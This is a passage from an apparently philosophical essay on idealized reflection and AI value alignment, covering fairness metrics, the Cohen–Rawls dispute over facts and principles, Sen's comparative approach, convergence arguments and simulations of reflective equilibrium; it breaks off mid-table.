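Researchers on algorithmic fairness ran into the same dispute when they tried to make automated decisions just. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that most work in the field is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers choose an ideal, such as that sex should make no difference to who gets hired. They turn it into a metric, a formula for how far two groups are from equal treatment. Then they adjust the algorithm to perform as well as possible while keeping that distance small. A simple metric is demographic parity, which requires the same rate of favorable decisions in each group:

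P(hired | group A) = P(hired | group B)

Fazelpour and Lipton think this method misses some injustices. A judge who refuses parole to every defendant, whatever the facts, satisfies demographic parity. The metric also measures only the size of a gap, so it treats gaps with different causes alike. In American higher education, the gap between white and East Asian students and the gap between white and Black students both violate parity. The first exists despite a history of discrimination against Asian Americans, while the second is partly a result of discrimination against Black Americans.

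The method can also lead to bad remedies. In an earlier experiment, Lipton and colleagues used real admissions data from a computer science graduate program to test a type of algorithm that must equalize admission rates for men and women without using gender in its decisions. The algorithm relied on proxies for gender, including applicants' chosen subfields. It equalized the overall rates by favoring applicants in areas that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction. This disadvantaged all applicants, including women, in the fields with the fewest women, such as machine learning.

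Finally, a metric does not show who should act. If schools discriminate and employers then hire by educational record, the hiring figures will show a gap, but not how much of it the employer is responsible for or entitled to correct.

Mathematicians and computer scientists had also proved that several popular metrics usually conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second would repay. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people and make no mistakes in either group, but the approval rates would be 50% and 20%. To make both rates 35%, the lender would have to refuse 15 people in the first group who would have repaid and approve 15 in the second who would default.

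Fazelpour and Lipton take such results to show that one decision-maker cannot bring about a fair world alone, and that closing one gap can widen another. The lender controls only the lending decisions, and the difference in repayment comes from a long history involving many others. Their conclusion is more modest than the one some people drew, that fairness is impossible. If an ideal has several parts, the lender cannot tell from it which gap to close.

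Their alternative comes from the political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who treats ideals as hypotheses. On her approach, people begin with a complaint about an actual injustice, look for its causes, and work out who should change them. They then propose an ideal as a solution and revise it if it does not address the complaint. Debates over affirmative action show the difference. If a color-blind society is the standard, every race-conscious policy departs from it and should end. Treating color-blindness as a hypothesis instead means asking whether ending those policies now would reduce racial injustice, when it might well increase it.

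This seems a clear improvement, but it relies heavily on complaints. O'Neill's point about consent applies here too, because people with little power may not complain about arrangements they cannot change. And before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, its victims had no good way to say what was wrong. Researchers who wait for complaints could miss the injustices that Mills cares about most.

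The approach is also much harder to use than a metric. Fazelpour and Lipton want researchers to study how a system affects the society around it over time, and they say this will need human judgment for the foreseeable future. A metric is easy to compute and advertise. For example, the hiring company Pymetrics described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based only on demographic parity.

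Presumably, an AI could treat the result of computed reflection as a hypothesis too. It would have to act in small, reversible steps and count people's actual complaints as evidence that it had the ideal wrong. But the theory behind the ideal makes complaints easy to dismiss, because any complaint could be due solely to people not having reflected enough. To make the hypothesis testable, designers would have to say in advance which complaints would count against it.

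## Which facts idealized reflection may use

In nearly every definition of idealized reflection, people know all the relevant facts, but designers also have to decide how those facts may affect the result. Someone who learns that almost everyone is selfish might conclude either that justice should require less of people or that people are less just than they seemed. More information will not settle which conclusion is right. Rawls and G. A. Cohen disagreed about such cases because they disagreed about whether basic principles depend on facts at all.

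### Cohen's argument

Cohen (2003), in *Facts and principles*, argued that the most basic principles anyone holds do not rest on facts. By a principle he meant a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do. A fact is any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, sets out the premises as Cohen later stated them in a book. The argument goes like this:

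1. If a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does.
2. The explanation involves a more basic principle, which a person could still hold if the fact turned out to be false.
3. The series of more basic principles cannot go on forever.
4. So any principle that rests on a fact also rests, in the end, on a principle that does not. Cohen calls this a fact-insensitive principle.

Ronzoni and Valentini retell Cohen's example in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*. A woman believes people should keep their promises because people can safely pursue their projects only when others keep their word. Asked why that matters, she says people ought to help one another pursue their projects. If projects went just as well among promise-breakers, she would lose her reason for keeping promises but would still think people should help one another with their projects.

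She may have a factual reason for that belief too, namely that people can be happy only if they pursue their own projects. But this fact is relevant only if people ought to promote happiness. If it turned out that people were happiest following orders, she would stop caring about projects but still care about happiness. Cohen thinks there may be no further fact supporting this last principle. If she offers one, we can ask her the same question again.

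Cohen gives two reasons for thinking that the questions must end. Few people believe that there are infinitely many principles, and a person who had to keep giving reasons forever would not know why she holds the principles she does. He applies the argument only to people with a clear grasp of their principles and their reasons for them, which may exclude many people. In *Facts, Principles and the Third Man*, Ypi doubts that the regress stops so easily and compares it to one that Plato raised against his own theory of ideas.

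One can easily make a principle hold whatever the facts are by putting the relevant fact into an "if" clause, as in "If promises help people pursue their projects, keep them." *How Insensitive* objects that this is trivial and explains nothing. The article also suggests that an explanation can sometimes work by showing exactly what is valuable in a situation, without any more general principle. If so, Cohen's second premise, which seems the most doubtful of the three, is false.

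If the argument works, it also applies to the output of computed reflection. Suppose an AI correctly finds that people would want a certain policy after ideal reflection. That is a fact about people, so for Cohen it supports the policy only through a more basic principle, for example that an AI ought to do what people would want after ideal reflection. Mandle makes nearly the same point about any appeal to how people would be disposed under idealized circumstances. The AI might discover that reflective people also endorse this principle, but that would be another fact about people. This suggests that the designers have to supply the principle themselves.

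### Rawls's general facts

Rawls thought that even first principles depend on the facts of human life. He gave the parties in the original position general knowledge of economics and psychology because he believed they could not choose without it. He argued that a choice is well defined only if natural laws and other constraints limit the options, so "one cannot avoid assumptions about general facts."

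Cohen replied that Rawls had confused principles of justice with what Cohen called rules of regulation. People adopt a rule of regulation, such as a tax rate, for its effects, so they need to know the facts. But they judge those effects by principles that they did not adopt for their effects. On this view, Rawls's parties choose sensible rules for a society and mistake them for principles of justice.

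Mandle objects that people are surest of their moral judgments when they hold the facts fixed. Cohen himself found it "bewildering" to say what principles would suit beings who were like adult humans but lived for only 24 hours. Mandle prefers reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust principles and particular judgments to each other until the two fit.

In a comment on Mandle's article, the philosopher Tom Hurka replied that discovering a principle is different from explaining why it is true. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but people discovered gravity by watching things fall. Similarly, people might discover a fact-insensitive principle by thinking about ordinary cases full of facts. This distinction seems to save Cohen's argument, but not his advice that philosophers spend more time looking for such principles. It also means that an AI could use people's judgments about actual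 cases as evidence of their basic principles even if Cohen is right.

### The constructivist reply

Constructivists, including Rawls, hold that principles are valid because a suitable procedure produces them, not because they match independent moral truths. Ronzoni and Valentini argue that constructivists can accept the form of Cohen's argument without accepting his conclusion about where the chain of justification ends.

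The reason to act on the principles that a procedure such as the original position produces is that the procedure is the best way to justify principles without relying on independent moral truths. Theorists should avoid relying on such truths because nobody has a compelling proof that they exist or that they don't, and theorists ought not to start from assumptions beyond what they can plausibly claim to know. This last principle rests on no fact, as Cohen requires, but it is a rule about how to build theories and gives no direct instruction about how to treat anyone.

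Cohen expected a reply like this. He pointed out that Rawls designed the original position around the idea that people are free and equal, which is already a moral principle. Ronzoni and Valentini answer with an example of three people who need common rules. One wants a hierarchy, another wants ginger-haired people to get a larger share, and the third wants equality. None of them can prove the others wrong. If one proposes letting Rex decide everything, the others have no reason to agree unless they think Rex knows better. Equality here is a condition for justifying anything to people who disagree, and nobody has to assume it is valuable in itself.

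It is hard to get from doubt to equality. Suppose the admirer of ginger hair has an army and imposes the plan by force. Ronzoni and Valentini call this irrational, since anyone might turn out to be right. It looks more like a moral failure than an error in reasoning, because a person can admit to having no proof and still not care whether others accept the result. Ronzoni and Valentini concede that they have only sketched how a rule about theorizing could lead to rules of conduct. They have shown that Cohen's argument does not by itself refute constructivism, but not that constructivists can do without a moral starting point. Designers who hope to avoid moral assumptions by specifying only a procedure of reflection probably face the same problem.

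### Whether the result is idle

Another complaint is that Cohen may be right but that it makes no difference. Valentini, in *On the Messy "Utopophobia vs Factophobia" Controversy*, compares three principles: that a state with deep racial prejudice ought to adopt affirmative action, that any state ought to secure equality of opportunity, and that all agents, whether or not they live in a state, should make reasonable efforts to stop anyone from ending up worse off except by their own fault. The last applies almost everywhere but gives hardly any guidance on immigration or taxes. Adding facts does not fill the gap, because someone still has to decide what counts as a person's own fault.

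Cohen was not much troubled by this. He wanted political philosophers to ask "not what we should do but what we should think", even when the answer has no practical effect. *Political realism and fact-sensitivity* objects more strongly, arguing that people's willingness to endorse a political principle depends on factual judgments about how it would apply in politics. Cohen could answer that anyone who rejects a principle for its bad effects relies on another principle about which effects are bad.

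A better answer to the charge of idleness is that fact-insensitive principles matter most where conditions may change a great deal. A person who knows only the rule about promises will do as well as one who knows the reason for it until the facts change, when only the second person can tell whether to keep the rule. An AI powerful enough to carry out computed reflection would presumably change many conditions itself.

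### Talented people who want more pay

The dispute matters more in practice when the facts are about people's own motives. Suppose a society has equal numbers of more and less talented workers. If everyone gets the same pay, the talented don't work hard and everyone earns 50. If the talented may earn more, they work harder and get 80, while the others get 55. Rawls's principle that inequalities must benefit the least advantaged favors the unequal arrangement, because the less talented get 55 instead of 50.

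But the harder work produces 80 + 55 = 135 for each pair of workers. If the talented did the same work for equal pay, everyone would have 67.5. The inequality helps the worst off only because the talented refuse to work that hard without it. Cohen thought people who sincerely accepted Rawls's principle could not justify this refusal to those who earn 55. Rawls can reply that his principles apply to institutions and leave people free to choose their work for their own reasons. Cohen allowed people some freedom to favor themselves, but he did not consider a society fully just if its talented members demanded higher pay in this way.

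Rawls's method makes such motives hard to exclude. The parties must be able to commit honestly to the principles they choose, so they reject any they know people could not bring themselves to follow. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) tests this with a nastier motive. Suppose talented people by nature resent anyone less talented who is equally well off, and will not support institutions that bring this about. Rawls's parties would then have to favor distribution by talent, which would become part of perfect justice. Estlund grants that a society might have good reason to accommodate the resentment. He denies that doing so would make the society just, and he seems right.

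Estlund argues against the view that a theory of justice is false if human nature prevents people from ever meeting its demands. He imagines Bill, who dumps his garbage by the road because he is too selfish to bring himself to do anything else. Nobody would say that this releases Bill from the duty to stop. The same is true of Nina and Kim if they have the same excuse, and of the whole human race if everyone has it. Otherwise, cruelty would be permissible if people were cruel by nature.

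Estlund accepts that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But he counts people as able to do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. Bill would easily succeed, so he is able to stop even though he cannot muster the will. David Wiens disputes this step, as Estlund (2015) acknowledges in *Reply to Wiens*. A critic who counts willpower as part of ability will say that Bill cannot stop and so has no duty to. That is implausible for ordinary selfishness, though less so for phobias and addictions, which Estlund sets aside. Southwood also thinks that Estlund's objection fails, but that it points toward a better way of resisting appeals to human nature.

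A fear of heights might stop someone from crossing a glass bridge to save a life. Estlund would blame this person less for failing to cross, but would still say they had a duty to do it. He would be less forgiving of someone who could bring themselves to cross only when the person in danger was of their own race.

None of this means that anyone should build institutions that depend on people behaving better than they will. Estlund discusses an arrangement devised by Joseph Carens, in which taxes equalize everyone's income and people still try to earn as much as possible before tax. It would be foolish to set up this system if people would not make the effort. Estlund compares this to a professor who ought to agree to review a book and then write the review, but who will never write it if he agrees. Perhaps he should decline, even though he ought to agree and write it. Likewise, a society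 might have a duty to set up Carens's system and comply with it, but still do better not to set it up if people won't comply.

Estlund's general claim in *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020) is that a theory of justice is not defective for setting a standard that probably no society will ever meet. This is narrower than Cohen's thesis, because Estlund takes no position on whether basic principles rest on some facts. He objects only to letting human failings lower the standard, which makes his view easier to defend. But he does not try to say in general which motives are failings.

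### Sorting the facts

These arguments suggest treating three groups of facts differently in an idealized reflection, though applying the arguments to an AI this way is an inference.

**Facts about the world** include what a drug does, how a tax affects employment and which box holds Fred's diamond. The reflecting person should use all of them, since they determine which actions serve a given principle. Neither Cohen nor Rawls would object. But people get these facts wrong in predictable ways. Weinberg's *A Little Reality is a Dangerous Thing* cites an experiment in which people tended to think a lottery winner was a harder worker than a loser, although they knew the draw was random. People who want to believe the world is just may treat an injustice as an ordinary fact.

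**Facts about human motives** belong in any plan as predictions, because a plan that ignores how people will behave is likely to fail. But using them to lower the standard requires a further argument that the motive is reasonable. Carens's original rule would have forbidden parents to read bedtime stories to their children unless doing so raised the parents' earnings, and he later gave it up as too demanding. Estlund agrees that parents may put their children first to some extent, but because such partiality is reasonable, not because it is common.

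An AI should therefore report separately what justice requires and what to do given how people will behave. If it gives only one answer, nobody can tell whether people's selfishness has lowered the standard of justice or only changed the plan. CEV would not reliably separate the two, because it would remove a talented doctor's demand for extra pay if she wished she were more generous but keep it if she was content with herself.

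**Facts that technology could change** include scarcity, disease and perhaps human psychology. Weinberg argues that theorists who pride themselves on realism tend to treat such facts as permanent. A person whose poor eyesight rules out becoming an astronaut may decide that philosophy was the better career, and whole societies may adjust their ideals similarly. Conclusions that take these facts as fixed could stop applying if the facts change, but conclusions that assume them away may not suit anyone alive now. The sensible course is to state which conclusions depend on which changeable facts, and to ask separately whether those facts ought to change.

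### When the circumstances of justice lapse

Some of these changes might make justice pointless. David Hume, in *Of Justice*, imagines nature supplying everyone with everything they could want. Nobody would bother with property, just as nobody claims to own the air. He then imagines people who care as much about their neighbors' interests as their own, and who would therefore not need promises or boundary stones. He also thinks that the rules of property give way in desperate need, as after a shipwreck or in a starving city. Justice is useful only between these extremes, and Hume concludes that it binds no one where it is useless.

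Rawls adapted this idea and used the term "circumstances of justice" for the conditions in between. Resources are moderately scarce, and people have different plans and beliefs and take a limited interest in one another. He compares justice to physical courage, which people would have no occasion for if nothing threatened to injure or kill them.

Whether a principle survives when its circumstances no longer hold depends on how basic it is. Hume mentions that a country with plenty of land and little water may have property in water but none in land. If cheap desalination made water abundant there, owning it would serve no purpose and people could drop the rule, but the reason for the rule, that property should benefit the public, would still hold. Cohen could say the same of Hume's whole theory, since usefulness can't explain why people should be just unless they ought to do what is useful.

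Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?*, argues that people have been too quick to assume that justice would lapse in a much better world. He points out that justice can apply even where people don't need enforced rules. They might follow the same standard out of habit or conviction, with no threat of punishment, and still be acting justly. Moral perfection also wouldn't remove every conflict. If several people each have a dying parent and there is enough medicine to cure only one, none of them is wicked for wanting it, but someone still has to decide fairly who gets it.

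Justice applies wherever people have conflicting interests or disagree. Two people may both want a bridge over the river, for example, but disagree about how to build it. So if technology ended material scarcity, many questions of justice would probably remain, because people would still disagree and would still want things that only one of them can have.

Rough equality of power is another of Hume's conditions for justice that technology might remove. He thinks that if rational creatures lived among humans but were too weak ever to resist, humans would owe them gentle treatment but not justice. An AI might one day be that much more powerful than humans, and on Hume's account it would then owe them only gentle treatment. Estlund rejects the underlying idea that justice must benefit everyone, including the powerful. He points out that the strong might do better without any rules, and says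 that this has no bearing on what justice requires, though he does not argue for that last claim.

Estlund also notices a limit on any standard of this kind. If justice applies only where people are in conflict, the existence of conflict cannot itself be unjust. The case for ending scarcity therefore has to rest on some other value, such as people's welfare. The same goes for changing human psychology so that everyone wants the same things. That change might end the conflict, but justice would still apply to the decision to make it, because people who did not want the change would be in conflict with whoever proposed it.

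## Whether ideal conditions would produce one answer

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen describes three children quarreling over a flute and an adult who has to decide who gets it. Anne is the only one who can play it. Bob is so poor that he has no toys of his own. Carla spent months making the flute. Sen expects different theorists to find the answer obvious but disagree about what it is. An economic egalitarian would choose Bob, and a libertarian, who thinks people are entitled to what they make, would choose Carla. A utilitarian, who wants the most happiness overall, would lean toward Anne because she would enjoy the flute most, though Bob might gain even more because he has no toys.

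None of these theorists has made a factual mistake. The children accept one another's claims about who can play, who is poor and who made the flute, and they agree that it would benefit whoever gets it. They disagree about which principle should determine who gets it. Each principle is impartial, since a person with no stake in the flute could hold it.

Sen uses the example against Rawls, who thought that the parties in the original position would all choose the same principles. Sen argues that there are many impartial ways to balance equality against total benefit, and that Rawls had no convincing argument for ruling out all but his own. In a late book, Rawls accepted that his conception of justice is only one of a "family" of reasonable political conceptions. Sen thinks this concession has larger consequences than Rawls admitted, because a society needs one set of basic institutions and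 different conceptions would call for different ones.

The flute example shows that agreed facts and impartiality are not enough to settle every question of justice, but it does not rule out that something else could. Yudkowsky's extrapolated people would have far longer to think than the adult does, and they might find an unnoticed flaw in one of the principles. But anyone who expects them to find one needs a reason, because ignorance and self-interest, which usually explain disagreement, do not explain this one.

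### The Axiom of Rational Convergence

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that much thinking about AI alignment relies on an assumption they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It says that rational agents with ample time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would reach the same correct beliefs, values or plans. They call it an axiom because they think people can accept or reject it, like Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Geometry on a sphere does without Euclid's axiom and is still consistent.

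Leibo and colleagues abandon the idea that ideal conditions would produce one answer, mainly because some disagreements seem to survive more education, more information and more time to think. Some people think a fair share is an equal one, while others think it depends on need, effort or rank. People also differ about what makes an argument convincing. Some want repeatable experiments, and others defer to sacred texts, elders or communal discussion. People even find it hard to know which of their own rules matter, because they learn the important ones and the silly ones in the same way and get the same disapproval for breaking either. Leibo and colleagues also worry that anyone who believes in a single right answer will be tempted to force it on people who don't fit it.

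The empirical argument is weaker than it looks, because nobody has ever argued under ideal conditions. A disagreement that survives a university education might not survive a thousand years of careful thought. The argument about standards is better because it applies to ideal conditions too. Designers who want to improve people's reasoning have to say what good reasoning is, and people would disagree about that. But Leibo and colleagues go too far when they decline to assume convergence on any kind of question, including questions of fact, since everyone who opens Fred's box B will find the diamond. Leibo and colleagues more or less allow for this later, when they set apart disagreements that better information and discussion might resolve.

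Leibo and colleagues also borrow a contrast from the blogger Scott Alexander. In "mistake theory", people disagree because some have made errors, while in "conflict theory" they disagree because their interests and values differ. Leibo and colleagues count CEV as mistake theory because it treats people's present disagreements as noise and gives the idealized result priority over the wishes people express.

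They would replace the question of how to align AI with human values with the question of how people who disagree can live together. Societies manage this with courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise. Someone who loses a lawsuit may accept the ruling because the process was legitimate, while still thinking the judge was wrong. For AI, they propose four principles:

- Systems should know their context, since a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from corporate technical support.
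- Communities should be able to adjust the norms of the systems they use.
- Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval.
- Many overlapping authorities, from individual users to regulators, should share the decisions about what is appropriate.

This is a good description of how people get along, but it does not settle the hardest cases. Communities may adjust their systems only within "broader societal constraints", and somebody has to set those constraints. One of Leibo and colleagues' examples is a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. A court can resolve the dispute peacefully, but the judges need some view about whose claim is stronger, and the four principles do not give them one.

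### Acting only where wishes cohere

A defender of CEV can reply that CEV never relied on the axiom. Yudkowsky has said that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree, not that those wishes will necessarily agree. Where reflection could lead to several different outcomes, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself", which means keeping a good enough version of each outcome possible.

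This answers the objection that CEV assumes convergence. Leibo and colleagues already grant that careful versions of the proposal treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. Their other objection still holds, because wherever the idealized wishes agree, they take priority over people's actual wishes.

Holding back isn't neutral either. Carla had just finished making the flute when the other children tried to take it. If an AI left the matter open, she would presumably keep it, which is the outcome the libertarian favors.

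How often the AI would have to wait depends on how much people's reflective wishes have in common. It would seldom wait if they agreed about nearly everything, but if they agreed only on avoiding catastrophe, CEV would be little more than a safeguard.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, who helped to propose the long reflection, think it unlikely that most people with power would arrive at an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, they reach this conclusion even on the assumption that no early disaster or irreversible decision gets in the way.

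People today seem to agree on a great deal because nearly everyone values health, wealth and autonomy. These are useful for almost any purpose, so people can value them without agreeing about what they are for. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants will both favor curing diseases. With much more powerful technology, the first might want people to live in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left, and the second might see little value in such lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who leave the same spot are still close together after ten meters, even if they are heading in different directions. In the same way, people's agreement now is no guide to whether they would agree after much more reflection.

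The spread of liberal values over the last few centuries is not reassuring. People judge history by the values it gave them, so they would think it had moved in the right direction whichever way it went. Much of the progress also came from people who campaigned on their own behalf, which neither chickens nor people who don't exist yet can do.

Their main argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learned them would not care, or would prefer not to learn them. If there are none, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same conclusions. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that includes many nobody has ever had. People might also reflect in different ways, for example by giving different weights to intuition and simplicity. Carlsmith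 found this kind of indeterminacy within one person, and it can only increase across billions of people.

The argument depends on Moorhouse and MacAskill's assumption that a future must match the correct view closely to be even half as good as it could be. By that standard, a small disagreement about the best experiences counts as a failure to converge. People could fall far short of that standard and still agree that nobody should starve. Such limited agreement might be enough to make CEV useful.

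Moorhouse and MacAskill think reflection would more plausibly lead to either very little convergence or a broad convergence that includes many aliens and AIs than to the outcome many people expect, in which humans converge with one another but aliens and AIs do not. They think what humans have in common is too vague to pick out one precise answer, so if humans did converge, the cause would probably be something outside them that also drew other minds, such as much stronger arguments for one view. This suggests that designers should not count on shared humanity to make people's extrapolated wishes cohere in detail.

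### Trade between people who still disagree

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant and fairly familiar utopia, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, both would get nearly everything they want. Groups could also share resources. People who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might together create a society whose members were both blissful and wise. With bargains like these, the future could go well even if only a small minority held the correct view and cared about acting on it.

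Trade works badly between groups that want the same resources for incompatible purposes, such as worshipping different gods. Threats are a greater danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care hand over some of their wealth, and those people would be worse off whether or not they paid. A small group might also hold all the power, or a majority might ban what a minority values most. MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he estimates it at 5% to 10%.

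Trade also requires an initial division of property. If the flute is Carla's, she can rent it to Anne and perhaps buy Bob a toy. If it is Bob's, he can sell it to Anne, and Carla gets nothing for months of work. Each bargain may suit the people who make it, but who gains depends on who owned the flute first, which is what the children were quarreling about. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that the result of any bargaining depends on each side's prior power. So trade can make disagreement less harmful, but it cannot settle who is entitled to what.

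### Computer models of reflective equilibrium

Some philosophers have used computers to study convergence. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) presents a formal model of reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments that Mandle prefers. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) ran the model from many starting points to see how often they led to the same result.

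A person in the model has commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. A fixed list of valid arguments determines what follows from what. The model gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

Z = 0.55A + 0.35S + 0.10F

A (account) is how well the commitments match what the theory implies. S (systematicity) is higher when a few principles imply a lot. F (faithfulness) is how close the commitments are to the ones she started with. Freivogel used these weights for the main results.

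The program first looks for the theory that scores highest with the current commitments. It then keeps that theory and looks for the commitments that score highest with it, and alternates between these two steps until the result stops changing. It breaks ties at random. Freivogel counts the result as a full equilibrium only if no other combination scores higher and the theory implies exactly the sentences that the person accepts.

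In Freivogel's example, a person starts with three beliefs. A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. A bystander must not push someone in front of the trolley to save the five. The beliefs about framing and pushing fit the principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing one, but the belief about diverting does not. The program adopts the principle and reverses the belief about diverting, because one principle then covers every case and faithfulness has too little weight to preserve the exception. Someone who was surer of the exception than of the principle could reasonably keep the exception and reject the principle.

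For the main test, Freivogel randomly generated 13,000 sets of arguments, each about seven sentences, and tried two random starting points in each. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those led to only one. The rest led to several because of ties, so even one person could reach different equilibria from the same starting point. Two people agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one equilibrium, and both led to the same one in 648 of those pairs, or 27%.

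Other pairs of positions moved closer without becoming identical. Freivogel calls two positions compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% before reflection to 31% afterward.

Freivogel also took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points in each. Typically, about 870 starting points in a set reached full equilibrium, and they led to only 22 different end points. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several positions, but not just any position. But for every sentence in all 30 sets, at least one end point included it and at least one included its denial.

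The results also depend on the weights, as three of the settings that Freivogel tried show:

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Pairs with the same end point | Compatible pairs, before and after | Typical number of end points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18%, 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7%, 31% | 22 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13%, 23% | 55 |

People in the model agree more when they care more about having a simple theory and less about keeping their original beliefs. Freivogel thinks critics of reflective equilibrium have underestimated the effect of systematicity. But a shared taste for simplicity could also lead everyone to the same mistake, so the resulting agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

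Actual people might agree more or less often than this. Random starting points probably differ more than people's moral views do, which makes agreement harder in the model. But both people in each pair accept the same arguments and use the same weights, which makes agreement easier, and Leibo and colleagues and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to disagree about both. The model also uses only seven sentences, while Freivogel mentions a realistic application with more than a hundred, which is far too many for the program to search.

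Yudkowsky wanted people to grow up together, but the people in Freivogel's simulations never talk to one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modeled a whole community. They found it surprisingly difficult for the members to converge on a few equilibria, even though the model guaranteed that each member would reach one and put many constraints on how they deliberated.

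### What a set of answers can guide

If ideal reflection would lead to several answers, designers have to decide what an AI should do with them. Some philosophers expected several from the start. Baumberger and Brun quote David Lewis, who in 1983 described philosophers' common task as finding out "what equilibria there are that can withstand examination".

A set of answers can still settle a question if they all agree on it. Sen calls this plural grounding. Critics of the 2003 invasion of Iraq argued that the United States needed wider international agreement, that it was badly informed about Iraq's weapons, that its citizens had received distorted information, and that the war would not bring peace. Someone who accepts all four objections can conclude that the invasion was a mistake without deciding which objection matters most. Similarly, suppose a fourth child, Dan, asks for the flute.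 He is rich, cannot play and did nothing to make it. All three principles count against him, so the adult can turn him away with only a partial ranking of the children, without choosing among the other three.

This works only if the set is not too large. In Freivogel's test of every possible starting point, no sentence was common to all the end points, so an AI that acted only on unanimous conclusions would have had nothing to act on. Actual people do not start from every possible position, so their end points may have more in common. Yudkowsky also asks for strong agreement, not unanimity. But designers then have to decide how much agreement is enough, and their choice could determine what the AI does.

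People may also find it easier to agree on particular arrangements than on the theory behind them. *Incomplete Ideal Theory* (Berg 2019) takes this idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that judges can agree on a case while disagreeing about legal theory. Berg proposes an incomplete ideal of concrete features that people accept for different reasons. She thinks it would guide long-term reform better than a complete theory that few people accept, though she admits it is a poor way to find out which ideal is justified. An AI could look for such features in the results of different kinds of reflection. The results might all include an end to famine, for example, but differ on nearly everything else.

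Where the answers conflict, an AI could favor actions that keep several of them possible. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state of the world from which society could find its way to a very good future. He suggests that in such a state existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain open, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. People can work toward viatopia without knowing which future is best. But the goal is not neutral, because someone whose ideal society has no room for rival views would see little good in letting them flourish.

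Some decisions cannot wait, so someone has to choose. The adult could draw lots among Anne, Bob and Carla, or make them take turns. Carla can fairly object that either method treats her flute as common property. But the adult would be openly choosing among defensible answers, and would have no grounds for telling the children who lost that they would have agreed if they had thought about it longer.

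## Ranking options without knowing the best

The adult in Sen's flute example can turn Dan away without deciding which of the other children has the best claim. Sen thinks many practical questions about justice are like this. He argued this in a 2006 article and again in *The Idea of Justice*, where he says that a description of a perfectly just society is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing among real options. His comparative approach is to rank the available options directly. If he is right, designers might be able to choose sensibly among ways of building an AI without first working out where human reflection would end.

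### Mountains, paintings and wine

Sen points out that knowing Everest is the tallest mountain in the world doesn't help someone who wants to know whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley. That person has to compare those two. His political example is the United States in 2007, when more than 40 million people had no medical insurance. If everyone had been insured and all its other problems had stayed the same, the country would still not have been perfectly just. A theory that only sorts societies into just and unjust would therefore treat the two versions alike, though the insured one is plainly less unjust. Similarly, eighteenth-century opponents of slavery could call for abolition without first working out everything else that was wrong with their societies.

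Knowing which option is best may not help someone rank the others. A person who is certain that the Mona Lisa is the finest picture in the world still has to choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. Sen gives two reasons why she can't do this by picking whichever is more like the Mona Lisa. One is that things differ in several respects at once. Suppose one country censors its newspapers and another does little for its poorest citizens. To judge which is further from a society with neither fault, someone has to decide how much each fault matters, and a description of the faultless society does not settle that.

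The other reason is that resembling the best is not the same as being better. Sen imagines someone who prefers red wine to white but would rather drink either than a mixture of the two. The mixture is more like red wine than white wine is, and she likes it least. (The second-best theorem in economics gives a further reason to distrust resemblance.)

Sen accepts that a single theory could both describe a perfect society and rank imperfect ones. He calls this a "conglomerate" theory and insists only that neither part follows from the other.

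The formula in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* is already comparative in this sense, because the AI only has to compare the actions open to it, not identify the best possible world. One can infer that Sen's complaint about ideals does not apply to this version of computed reflection. However, the formula ranks all possible worlds by giving each one a number, and Sen doubts that a complete ranking is always available.

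### Using a ranking with gaps

Sen thinks some gaps in a ranking are permanent. People may never be able to get the information they lack, or they may know everything relevant and still have no way to weigh some considerations against each other. A ranking with gaps, called a partial ordering, can still be good enough for the decision at hand.

Suppose a company has to choose what its AI should act on, and there are four proposals:

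- A: the requests that people currently make
- B: norms that the affected groups negotiate
- C: what people would want after idealized reflection
- D: a fixed rulebook that the company writes without consulting anyone

The company judges them by three criteria. The rankings are stipulations for the sake of the example, not findings about real proposals.

| Criterion | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
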